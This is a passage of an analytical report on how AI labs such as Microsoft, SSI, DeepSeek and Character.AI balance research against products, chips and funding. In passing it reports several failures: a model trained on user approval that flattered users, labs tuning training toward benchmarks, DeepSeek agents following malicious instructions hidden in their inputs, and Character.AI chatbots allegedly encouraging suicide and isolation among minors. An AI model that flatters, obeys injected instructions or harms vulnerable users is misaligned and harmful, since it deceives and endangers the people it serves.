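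Suleyman ran both Copilot and the new team for only four months. In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who now reports directly to Nadella. Suleyman kept responsibility for the models and the superintelligence work. The change took Microsoft's chatbot away from its head of research, whereas Google had put a chatbot app inside its lab to bring research and products closer.

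The change may have been a way to protect research, a demotion for Suleyman because Copilot had a far smaller audience than ChatGPT, or both. He can now work on models without answering for Copilot's user numbers, but the models still have to serve Microsoft's products, because one stated goal was to make AI cheaper for the company to run at scale. In April, Microsoft began selling three of them to cloud customers, for transcribing speech, generating speech and making images. These tools are useful but far from superintelligence, and a team that wasn't set up to pursue superintelligence might have made them too.

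Microsoft has been unusually open about how it divides its chips. Amy Hood, the finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that the company's own products, such as Copilot for office work and for programmers, come first, followed by research and development, and that Azure, the cloud business, gets the rest. Azure's revenue had grown by 39 per cent, and Hood said growth would have been above 40 per cent if Azure had received all of the newest chips. Azure took in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, or about $19 billion a quarter, so one percentage point of growth was worth roughly $190 million a quarter.

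Hood was defending the decision to hold chips back from Azure. The figure also shows the pressure researchers face at a company that rents out chips, where an executive can use the market price to calculate the sales lost to an experiment. Microsoft's much older research division, which has worked on long-term problems since 1991, is separate from Suleyman's organisation but also needs chips.

### What the profits protect

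The heads of the three frontier efforts all answer to a chief executive, with no product executive in between.

| Company | Head of frontier models | Reports to | Also responsible for AI products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, since August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Sundar Pichai | Yes, including the Gemini app |
| Meta, under its August 2025 structure | Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes, through a separate group |
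| Microsoft, since March 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman | Satya Nadella | No, Copilot has its own head |

The companies' profits have protected these efforts from their own failures. After Llama 4 embarrassed Meta, Zuckerberg spent much more. Google's revenue grew by 24 per cent even though its flagship model was months late. Hill-Smith told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well in AI overall without it. A lab that raises money on the strength of its latest model can't withstand many delays like Google's.

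If Google can prosper with the third-best model, a future chief executive could decide that the best one isn't worth the price, which could hurt researchers. Hassabis seems to understand this. He told Fortune that he sees his lab as the "engine room" for products such as Chrome and YouTube, and supplying those products is a good way to make sure the rest of the company needs the lab.

Research unrelated to the main models has had much less protection. DeepMind developed AlphaFold during years when Google's search business was safe and the lab's work had little to do with it, so Google had little reason to interfere. Once a chatbot threatened search, language models became too important for Google to leave alone, and DeepMind's other research had to compete with them for chips. FAIR went through something similar after Meta decided it was falling behind.

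The money is also less plentiful than it was. The Next Web reports that Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on computing, was $91.4 billion in 2025, and that in the spring the company expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. By July it was spending more cash than it brought in, for the first time since it went public in 2004, according to Albergotti. Google can still borrow easily, but a company that has to borrow for its chips will want to know when they'll pay for themselves, and researchers on a five-year project have no good answer.

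Some people who wanted to work on such projects have moved outside the labs. LeCun has his own investors. Isomorphic, which is still part of Alphabet, raised $600 million in 2025. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, are setting up a public benefit corporation to speed up discoveries in science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor and cloud supplier. Pichai and Hassabis announced the company in the same message that put Gemini and the rest of the lab's research under one manager.

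## Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek: research before products

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, well before LeCun or Dean left their labs. He had led the Superalignment team there with Leike. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a superintelligence. Like SSI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek put research ahead of products and did not depend on customers for research money, but it gave its models away. A hedge fund was already paying for DeepSeek's work when SSI was founded.

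### One goal and one product

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) called itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders wrote that this focus would spare them the distraction of product cycles, and that their business model kept safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. Fortune (2024) described the website with the statement as bare-bones, and SSI has added little to it since.

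The plan removes several of the pressures that OpenAI and Google struggled with. With no product to run, the company doesn't have to take chips from experiments to serve a surge of free users, or rush safety tests to meet a launch date. But the founders didn't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or who could stop the work if it fell behind.

Investors have put a great deal of money into this plan. FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, current in mid-November 2026, lists three funding rounds.

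| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn |
| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn |
| July 2026 | $5bn, from Nvidia | not disclosed |

SSI's funding rounds add up to $8 billion, or about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees, though press reports often give the total as $7 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia had joined the investors by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025). SSI has not publicly released a model, product or research paper.

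### Sutskever's "maybe"

In the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still saw a lot of merit in the plan, because companies that compete in the market face hard trade-offs and he wanted SSI to come out only when it was ready. But he gave two reasons why the company might release something earlier.

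The practical reason was that building superintelligence might take a long time. Sutskever's own forecast for a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years. The other reason was that the world benefits from seeing powerful AI. He thinks even people who work on AI can't really imagine such a system from reading an essay, and that governments and companies will take safety much more seriously once they have seen one working. He said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally, and that this might affect SSI's plans.

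This is close to the argument OpenAI made for iterative deployment when it released ChatGPT. Sutskever left open how early a release would have to be. He told Patel that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the question was what a lab releases first. A lab could release gradually and still start with something far more capable than anything the public had used.

SSI hasn't formally changed its position. Its joint announcement with Nvidia eight months later still described it as a straight-shot lab with one product.

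### The Nvidia deal and the model that did not appear

NVIDIA (2026) announced on 27 July that it was investing in SSI and giving it access to Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI systems. The companies did not disclose the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman, of Reuters, that it was $5 billion. SSI said its research had become "worth scaling" and that the money would increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

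A few days later Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that the company would launch its first model in August. Another hint came on 25 August, when Martin Casado, a partner at SSI investor Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the model or the lab, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) acknowledges. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described a model that updates its own weights while reading a document.

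SSI launched nothing in August and had still released nothing by mid-November. The rumour had rested on Baker's remark. He was well placed to know SSI's plans, but he also owned a stake that would gain value from excitement about them. The other posts seemed to confirm his remark only because people already expected a model from SSI.

FutureSearch now gives SSI an 8 per cent chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, down from 38 per cent in August. For the period to the end of 2028, it gives a 42 per cent chance to nothing public, 30 per cent to a research publication or demonstration, 21 per cent to a hosted model or API, and 7 per cent to consumer and enterprise products combined. These are one forecaster's judgements about a very secretive company. FutureSearch also misdates the Patel interview to July 2026, which makes Sutskever's softer position look like a more recent sign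 of a coming release than it is.

### How far $8 billion goes

Before the Nvidia deal, SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever told Patel that the gap was smaller than it looked because other labs need much of their computing power to serve users, pay for engineers and salespeople, and have their researchers spend time on product features. He added that they split what remains for research between many projects, while SSI could put everything into a few ideas.

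A rough calculation gives him some support. If SSI had spent $1 billion on compute in 2025 and already had its present 50 employees, it would have spent $20 million per employee. OpenAI's research group of about 500 had between $8 billion and $10.6 billion of compute that year, or $16 million to $21 million per person.

The average matters less when an idea needs one very large test. A final training run like GPT-4.5's, which cost about $346 million, would have taken a third of SSI's budget for the year in this example. Sutskever thinks SSI can prove its ideas without runs of that size. He pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped create, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and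 Sutskever agreed. SSI went to Nvidia once its research seemed ready to scale, which is consistent with both points.

It also makes SSI much more expensive to run. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research for now and that the answer would "reveal itself". Suppose SSI was spending $300 million a year on compute before the deal (again, an invented number). At the same prices, ten times as much compute would cost $3 billion a year, and $8 billion would last less than three years even if SSI had spent none of it yet. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the money might last longer, but the earliest date in Sutskever's forecast was late 2030. SSI will probably need more money from investors before it builds what it promised them, unless it starts selling something.

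### Research without users

SSI has no thumbs-up button, so it can't repeat OpenAI's mistake of training a model to flatter its users. With no product to launch, it also has less reason to chase high scores on public tests. Sutskever suspects that researchers at other labs design training tasks that resemble those tests because they want their next release to score well. The model then does well on the tests but disappoints people who use it for real work. He compares it to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes brilliant at it, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and had better judgement. OpenAI's coding models had much the same problem before 2025.

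But OpenAI fixed those models by studying how programmers really work, and SSI has no customers to watch. Its staff can use their own models for research, as Anthropic's do with Claude Code, but fifty people who share an office culture and a scientific outlook will miss a lot of what goes wrong when strangers use a system. Patel made this argument about safety, saying that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mainly because people used them, found failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of a technology that engineers had made safe mostly by thinking about it in advance.

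Sutskever's idea of superintelligence makes SSI's lack of users a bigger problem. He imagines releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Deployment would then involve trial and error, and SSI couldn't complete its product in private because some of the most important learning would happen among users. Its first users would be given its most powerful system, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would already have spent years finding out how people misuse weaker ones.

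SSI may be able to learn from some of that experience, because other labs publish accounts of their failures, including OpenAI's long report on the Hugging Face break-in. But those reports won't cover faults specific to SSI's technical approach, which SSI thinks distinguishes it from other labs.

### Judging safety from outside

SSI hasn't released a model for outsiders to test, or explained how it would decide that one was safe. Researchers found many of the faults in ChatGPT and Claude by experimenting with them, and the labs that make them publish safety reports when they release a new model. With SSI, outsiders have to rely mostly on Sutskever's reputation and the fact that he has given up easy revenue.

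Nvidia is one exception. It said in its announcement that it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, which the companies describe as a route to powerful and robustly aligned AI. Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge whether a method will run efficiently on a very large computer, but less obviously qualified to judge whether it is safe. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the answer.

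SSI could do better without releasing a product. It could let independent evaluators test its models under a confidentiality agreement, and publish in advance which results would make it stop training. It could also share its alignment research but keep secret the methods that make its models more capable. Some ideas would be hard to separate this way. Sutskever believes that unreliable generalisation, a model's tendency to behave badly in situations unlike its training, underlies both the weakness of today's models and the difficulty of aligning them. If he is right, a paper explaining how to fix it would also help every competitor build more capable models.

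Because SSI works in secret, its safety research helps nobody else until the company releases something, even if the work is excellent. If another lab builds superintelligence first, that release may come too late. By contrast, when Anthropic finds a better way to test a model for deception and publishes it, other labs can use it the same month.

If SSI's model does learn continually, testers will have a further problem, because the model may learn something after a test that changes how it behaves. Eliabayev, an expert quoted in Globes, warned that constant learning could change the model's nature in unexpected ways and that nobody had shown it would be safer than other models. He was commenting on rumours, but the concern applies to any system of the kind Sutskever described to Patel.

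### Whether investors are more patient than customers

Investors put less constant pressure on a lab than customers do. Customers can leave at any time, and managers see customer numbers daily, whereas investors decide whether to fund the lab only every year or two. SSI's investors also knew from the start that it planned no revenue, so they have little reason to object to its having none. When Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, Sutskever could refuse and carry on.

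Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that his cofounder had "in some sense said yes" to the offer and so had got a lot of money sooner. He added that nobody else from SSI joined Meta. That is an impressive record for a small company whose staff could earn fortunes elsewhere, but employees of a lab with no revenue need patience too, because their shares are worth something only if a buyer or a later investor pays for them.

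Investors press a lab less often than customers do, but each has more influence because there are far fewer of them. Losing a thousand subscribers would barely affect OpenAI, but if SSI's main backers declined to join its next funding round, it would have to shrink, sell itself or find a product quickly. Globes reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It listed backers such as Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia but gave no source for the claim, so the report is weak evidence, though some investors have probably asked.

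Investors can also distort research in the way that Holmström and Milgrom's multitask argument predicts, by tempting a lab to favour work that is easier to show. SSI has no customers, but it still has to persuade investors to fund its next stage, and a demonstration that a model learns ten times faster will impress them more than evidence that it is unlikely to deceive anyone. The founders can resist this temptation, and Sutskever seems more likely than most to do so.

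Nvidia is an unusual investor because it also sells the chips. Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of Nvidia's $5 billion on Nvidia systems that cost $1 billion to make. Nvidia has then spent a net $2 billion for a $5 billion stake. That makes it easier for Nvidia to wait for a product, although it benefits less if it could have sold the same chips to someone else. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), published on the day of the SSI announcement, reports fears that such arrangements could spread losses through the financial system. If demand for AI chips fell, SSI's biggest backer might lose patience at the same time as everyone else.

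### DeepSeek and an audience it had not sought

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he ran. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls tightened. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue AGI. He had spoken to venture capitalists, but they wanted a commercial product sooner than he planned to offer one.

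Unlike SSI, DeepSeek released its work early and often, publishing detailed papers and letting anyone download its models. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later, its free chatbot app was the most downloaded in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

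DeepSeek kept its app free, without advertising, and went on publishing, whereas a product-first company would have hired a large consumer team and started selling subscriptions. When its servers filled up, DeepSeek limited new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks. In February it stopped developers from adding money to their API accounts for almost three weeks because it didn't have the chips to serve them. DeepSeek had given R1 away, so Microsoft, Tencent and others soon offered the model on their own computers.

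At the end of February, DeepSeek published unusually exact figures on what it took to serve its users. Over one 24-hour period, it ran its models on an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that cost $87,072. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned about $562,000 if everybody had paid R1's full API price, but its real revenue was much lower because the app and website were free.

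At that rate, serving these users would cost about $32 million a year, which a successful hedge fund can afford. The number of chips was a more serious problem, because users were occupying nearly as many as the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underlying R1. The company reduced the conflict by moving chips to research and training at night, when fewer people were using the chatbot. OpenAI would gain less from doing this because it has users in every time zone.

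Liang had explained his priorities in a Chinese interview in 2024, before the app existed. He thought AI was in a period of technical invention rather than applications, and he hoped other companies would build consumer and business products on DeepSeek's models while his staff worked on the models. He said the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money. An app with tens of millions of users was therefore tying up chips, the resource DeepSeek found hardest to replace, and bringing in money it didn't much need.

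Putting research first weakened DeepSeek's position with consumers. By August 2025 ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had overtaken it in monthly users in China, according to the research firm QuestMobile. Fame also brought DeepSeek pressure from the government, even though it had no demanding customers or investors. The Financial Times reported the same month that Chinese authorities had encouraged it to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the model.

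DeepSeek's approach looked much the same in early 2026. Around the New Year it published papers, co-authored by Liang, on two changes to language model design. High-Flyer's funds had reportedly returned more than 50 per cent on average in 2025. The clearest sign of a change would be a paid subscription, advertising or a large outside shareholder. High-Flyer's support could also end for reasons unrelated to AI, since a couple of bad years in the stock market would leave it with less money to give.

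DeepSeek shows that a lab can put research first and still let people use its models, but not that such a lab will put safety first. Soon after R1's release, researchers at Cisco gave it 50 harmful prompts, and it refused none of them. An American government evaluation later that year found that agents built on a newer version of R1 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The American agency had an interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, but anyone who doubts its results can download the model and repeat the tests. Outsiders can't test SSI's models, so they can't check whether those models are safer.

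### The newer research-first companies

FutureSearch uses the word "neolabs" for billion-dollar start-ups founded by researchers who left the large labs. Jerry Tworek's Core Automation was still raising money in August 2026. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human writing. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 to build AI scientists that can run physical experiments. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is less strict about putting research first, since it already sells a service for customising models. NVIDIA, an investor in Thinking Machines, says the lab will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, more than half the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. FutureSearch expects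 SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts in 2028.

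## Character.AI: a consumer business that outlived its research lab

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 with nearly the opposite plan to Sutskever's. They thought the right consumer product would lead a small company towards AGI. Their company, Character.AI, trained its own models and attracted about 20 million monthly users. In 2024 the founders returned to Google and Character.AI stopped training large models. Its chatbot business carried on before filing for bankruptcy in October 2026.

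### A product meant to lead to AGI

Shazeer co-invented the Transformer, and De Freitas had created Meena, the chatbot that Google renamed LaMDA and declined to release. In an interview transcribed by CEOInterviews, Shazeer said that start-ups can release products and learn from them faster than large companies, partly because start-ups worry less about their brand and safety.

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Users could write a short description of a character and then talk to it, or pick one someone else had made. Fortune (2023) found 20 versions of Mickey Mouse on the site and foresaw legal trouble.

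Shazeer told the same interviewer that he wanted Character.AI to be "an AGI company and a product-first company", which it would manage by choosing a product "that forces us to work on the right things". a16z, the venture capital firm that led the company's 2023 funding round, said AI friends were the first use Shazeer saw for AGI. The founders' aim was "personalized superintelligence", according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

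This made some sense, because a companion has to talk about almost anything and so needs a general model. It also matters little if a fictional pirate gets a date wrong, so the company could release a model that was too unreliable for a search engine. But when mistakes matter little to a product's users, its researchers have little reason to remove them. Companion users mostly need the model to stay in character, whereas programmers who use Claude Code need it to reason through long tasks, and so do the researchers who build it.

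### Twenty million users, and what they paid

Shazeer said the computing to train an early model cost about $2 million, according to CEOInterviews' *Noam Shazeer*. In 2023 investors put $150 million into Character.AI at a $1 billion valuation, and by the time of the Google deal it had raised $193 million in total.

People used the service heavily. The company said in 2023 that active users spent about two hours a day on it, and Shazeer spoke of 450 million messages a day. By early 2026 it was handling more than a billion queries a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. The number of users hardly grew, however. 20VC's *Noam Shazeer*, a podcast episode from 2023, has 20 million users in its title, and Sacra was still using roughly that figure for 2025. (The CEOInterviews profile gives 20 million as a daily figure, but other sources count by the month.)

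Few of these users paid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from a court declaration by the company's last chief executive, Colin Adams. Subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month. At the standard price of $9.99, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4 per cent of 20 million users. Revenue from all sources, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company spent more than that on computing alone in every period for which Adams gave a figure.

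| Period | Average monthly spending on compute | Shortfall if every month had matched the best for revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8m | $8.5m |
| 2025 | $10.0m | $4.7m |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0m | $1.7m |

Character.AI spent about two hundredths of a cent on each query ($7 million a month for a billion queries a day), whereas Altman had put the cost of a ChatGPT exchange at several cents in December 2022. But if Character.AI still had 20 million monthly users, they each sent an average of 50 queries a day, which cost the company 35 cents per user per month. Even in its best month, it earned only 27 cents per user.

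Heavier use made this worse, because a subscriber who talks for four hours a day pays the same $9.99 as one who talks for ten minutes, and a free user pays nothing. Capital Brief, summarising a Financial Times interview, reports that most users were between 13 and 25, an age when people have a lot of time and little money.

Sacra notes that Replika, a much smaller companion app, earns more per user than Character.AI because it relies more on subscriptions. Companion apps as a group took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Companionship can be a business, but its revenue is small next to the cost of frontier research. Even at its best monthly revenue, Character.AI would have needed more than five years to pay for one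 final training run like GPT-4.5's, not counting the cost of the experiments that come first or of serving users.

### The founders go back to Google

In early August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 researchers. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the shares' value in the 2023 round. Google made Shazeer one of the technical leads of Gemini.

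Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that October why the company would stop building its own large models. Training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", he said, and was hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget". *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) groups the deal with similar ones that Microsoft made with Inflection and Amazon with Adept. Critics said the large companies were structuring such deals to avoid the antitrust review that a full takeover would bring.

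About a fifth of the staff had gone to Google. Those who remained adapted other companies' free models, first Meta's Llama 3.1 and later others, including DeepSeek's. Perella said the deal had left the company with enough money for 18 months.

Shazeer's plan had depended on the product paying for research, or at least on investors believing it eventually would. In 2022, OpenAI earned no more than the $30 million a year that Sacra estimates Character.AI was earning in July 2025, and OpenAI's computing bill was far larger. But Microsoft was willing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, and ChatGPT's audience kept growing. Character.AI had no backer on that scale and had stopped adding users, so its founders took their research to a company that already had the chips it required.

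### The deaths of minors, and the ban on open-ended chat

A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. His mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, arguing that the company had released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida claims go ahead, including claims that the app's design was defective, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

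Settlements don't establish what caused a death, and a teenager in distress may seek out a chatbot because of troubles that began elsewhere. But the claims were more about the product's basic design than any one bad answer. In a separate complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the service encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation among minors and exposed them to sexual content. The complaint quotes the company's marketing, which promised that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". Warm, lifelike characters that were always available kept people on the site for hours, and according to the lawsuits they also made it dangerous for children. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o after training it partly on users' approval, but most people had come to ChatGPT for help with something else, while Character.AI's main product was the relationship with the character.

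In October 2025 the company limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, and in late November it began removing open-ended chat for them. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement, a guided visual adventure in which the user makes choices. A story with a limited set of paths is much easier to check in advance than a free conversation. It is also less like having a friend, which the company presumably intended.

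Karandeep Anand, by then chief executive, wanted to turn the company into an entertainment business. In *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he described it as what you would get if Roblox, TikTok and the story-sharing site Wattpad "had a baby". The company had added advertising in mid-2025 and began selling extras inside the app in early 2026. It also replaced several popular models with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user told 404 Media that the new model seemed "lobotomized" and that it narrated the action but took little part in the dialogue.

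### Bankruptcy and the auction

*A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Anand left in September 2026 to become Disney's first chief technology officer and took much of his technical team with him. Other employees had already quit because they doubted the company would survive. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with more than $50 million in debts. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which Adams described as an improvement.

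*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the models, with an offer of over $32 million. The offer includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which a year earlier had ordered the company to stop using its characters, is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. A Delaware court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

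The attorneys general of 42 states objected to the handling of users' private conversations. The platform has about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI says that the buyer will get no accounts or data from under-18s, and that it is transferring adults' chats only so that those users can keep using the service.

The bid is about 3 per cent of the company's 2023 valuation, or roughly four months of its recent losses. Google had paid more than 80 times as much two years earlier. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, since a bankrupt company with lawsuits against it sells cheaply. But Google clearly thought most of the value lay in the researchers and what they knew.

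### Three causes of the failure

Weak revenue per user hurt Character.AI most. In the first eight months of 2026, the company would have lost money even if it had paid nothing for staff or lawyers and every month's revenue had matched its best month's. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

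The lawsuits harmed the company beyond the legal bills. They led to restrictions on some of the most devoted users, and a company facing claims over children's deaths will struggle to attract investors, advertisers or staff. Comparing monthly revenue before and after November 2025 would show how much the ban on open-ended chat cost. The company might have kept more of its adult users' goodwill if it hadn't tightened filters, added advertisements and switched to cheaper models all within a few months.

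The effect of losing the research team is harder to assess, because it also saved money. The company no longer had to pay for large training runs, and its spending on compute fell by about half between 2024 and 2026. But it was now building on models that any competitor could download, and it had lost the people best able to make a small model unusually good at conversation. The team's departure ended Character.AI as an AGI lab but probably only weakened the consumer business, which was already losing money.

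### What a larger lab would share

Free users cost every lab money, but OpenAI earns much more per user than Character.AI did. Its consumer revenue in July 2026 was running at about $20 billion a year, or about $17 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with about $3 per monthly user at Character.AI's peak. People will pay more for help with their work than for conversation with a fictional character. Koebler points out that the large labs can also cover losses in ways Character.AI couldn't, since OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, and Google and Meta have advertising profits. OpenAI can cover its losses this way only as long as investors are willing to keep funding it.

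A lab with 500 researchers can lose 30 of them and still train its next model, but a larger exodus could prevent it from doing so. When hundreds of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in November 2023, Microsoft offered them jobs. If they had accepted, OpenAI would have had a popular chatbot but few of the people who could build its successor. Character.AI was in that position nine months later.

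Legal liability applies most directly to large companies, and it grows with their audience. OpenAI already faces several lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, and Google became a defendant in the Character.AI cases through its ties to the founders. A large company can pay settlements that would ruin a start-up, but it will still have to decide how lifelike and affectionate its chatbot should be, and whether to offer the same one to 14-year-olds.
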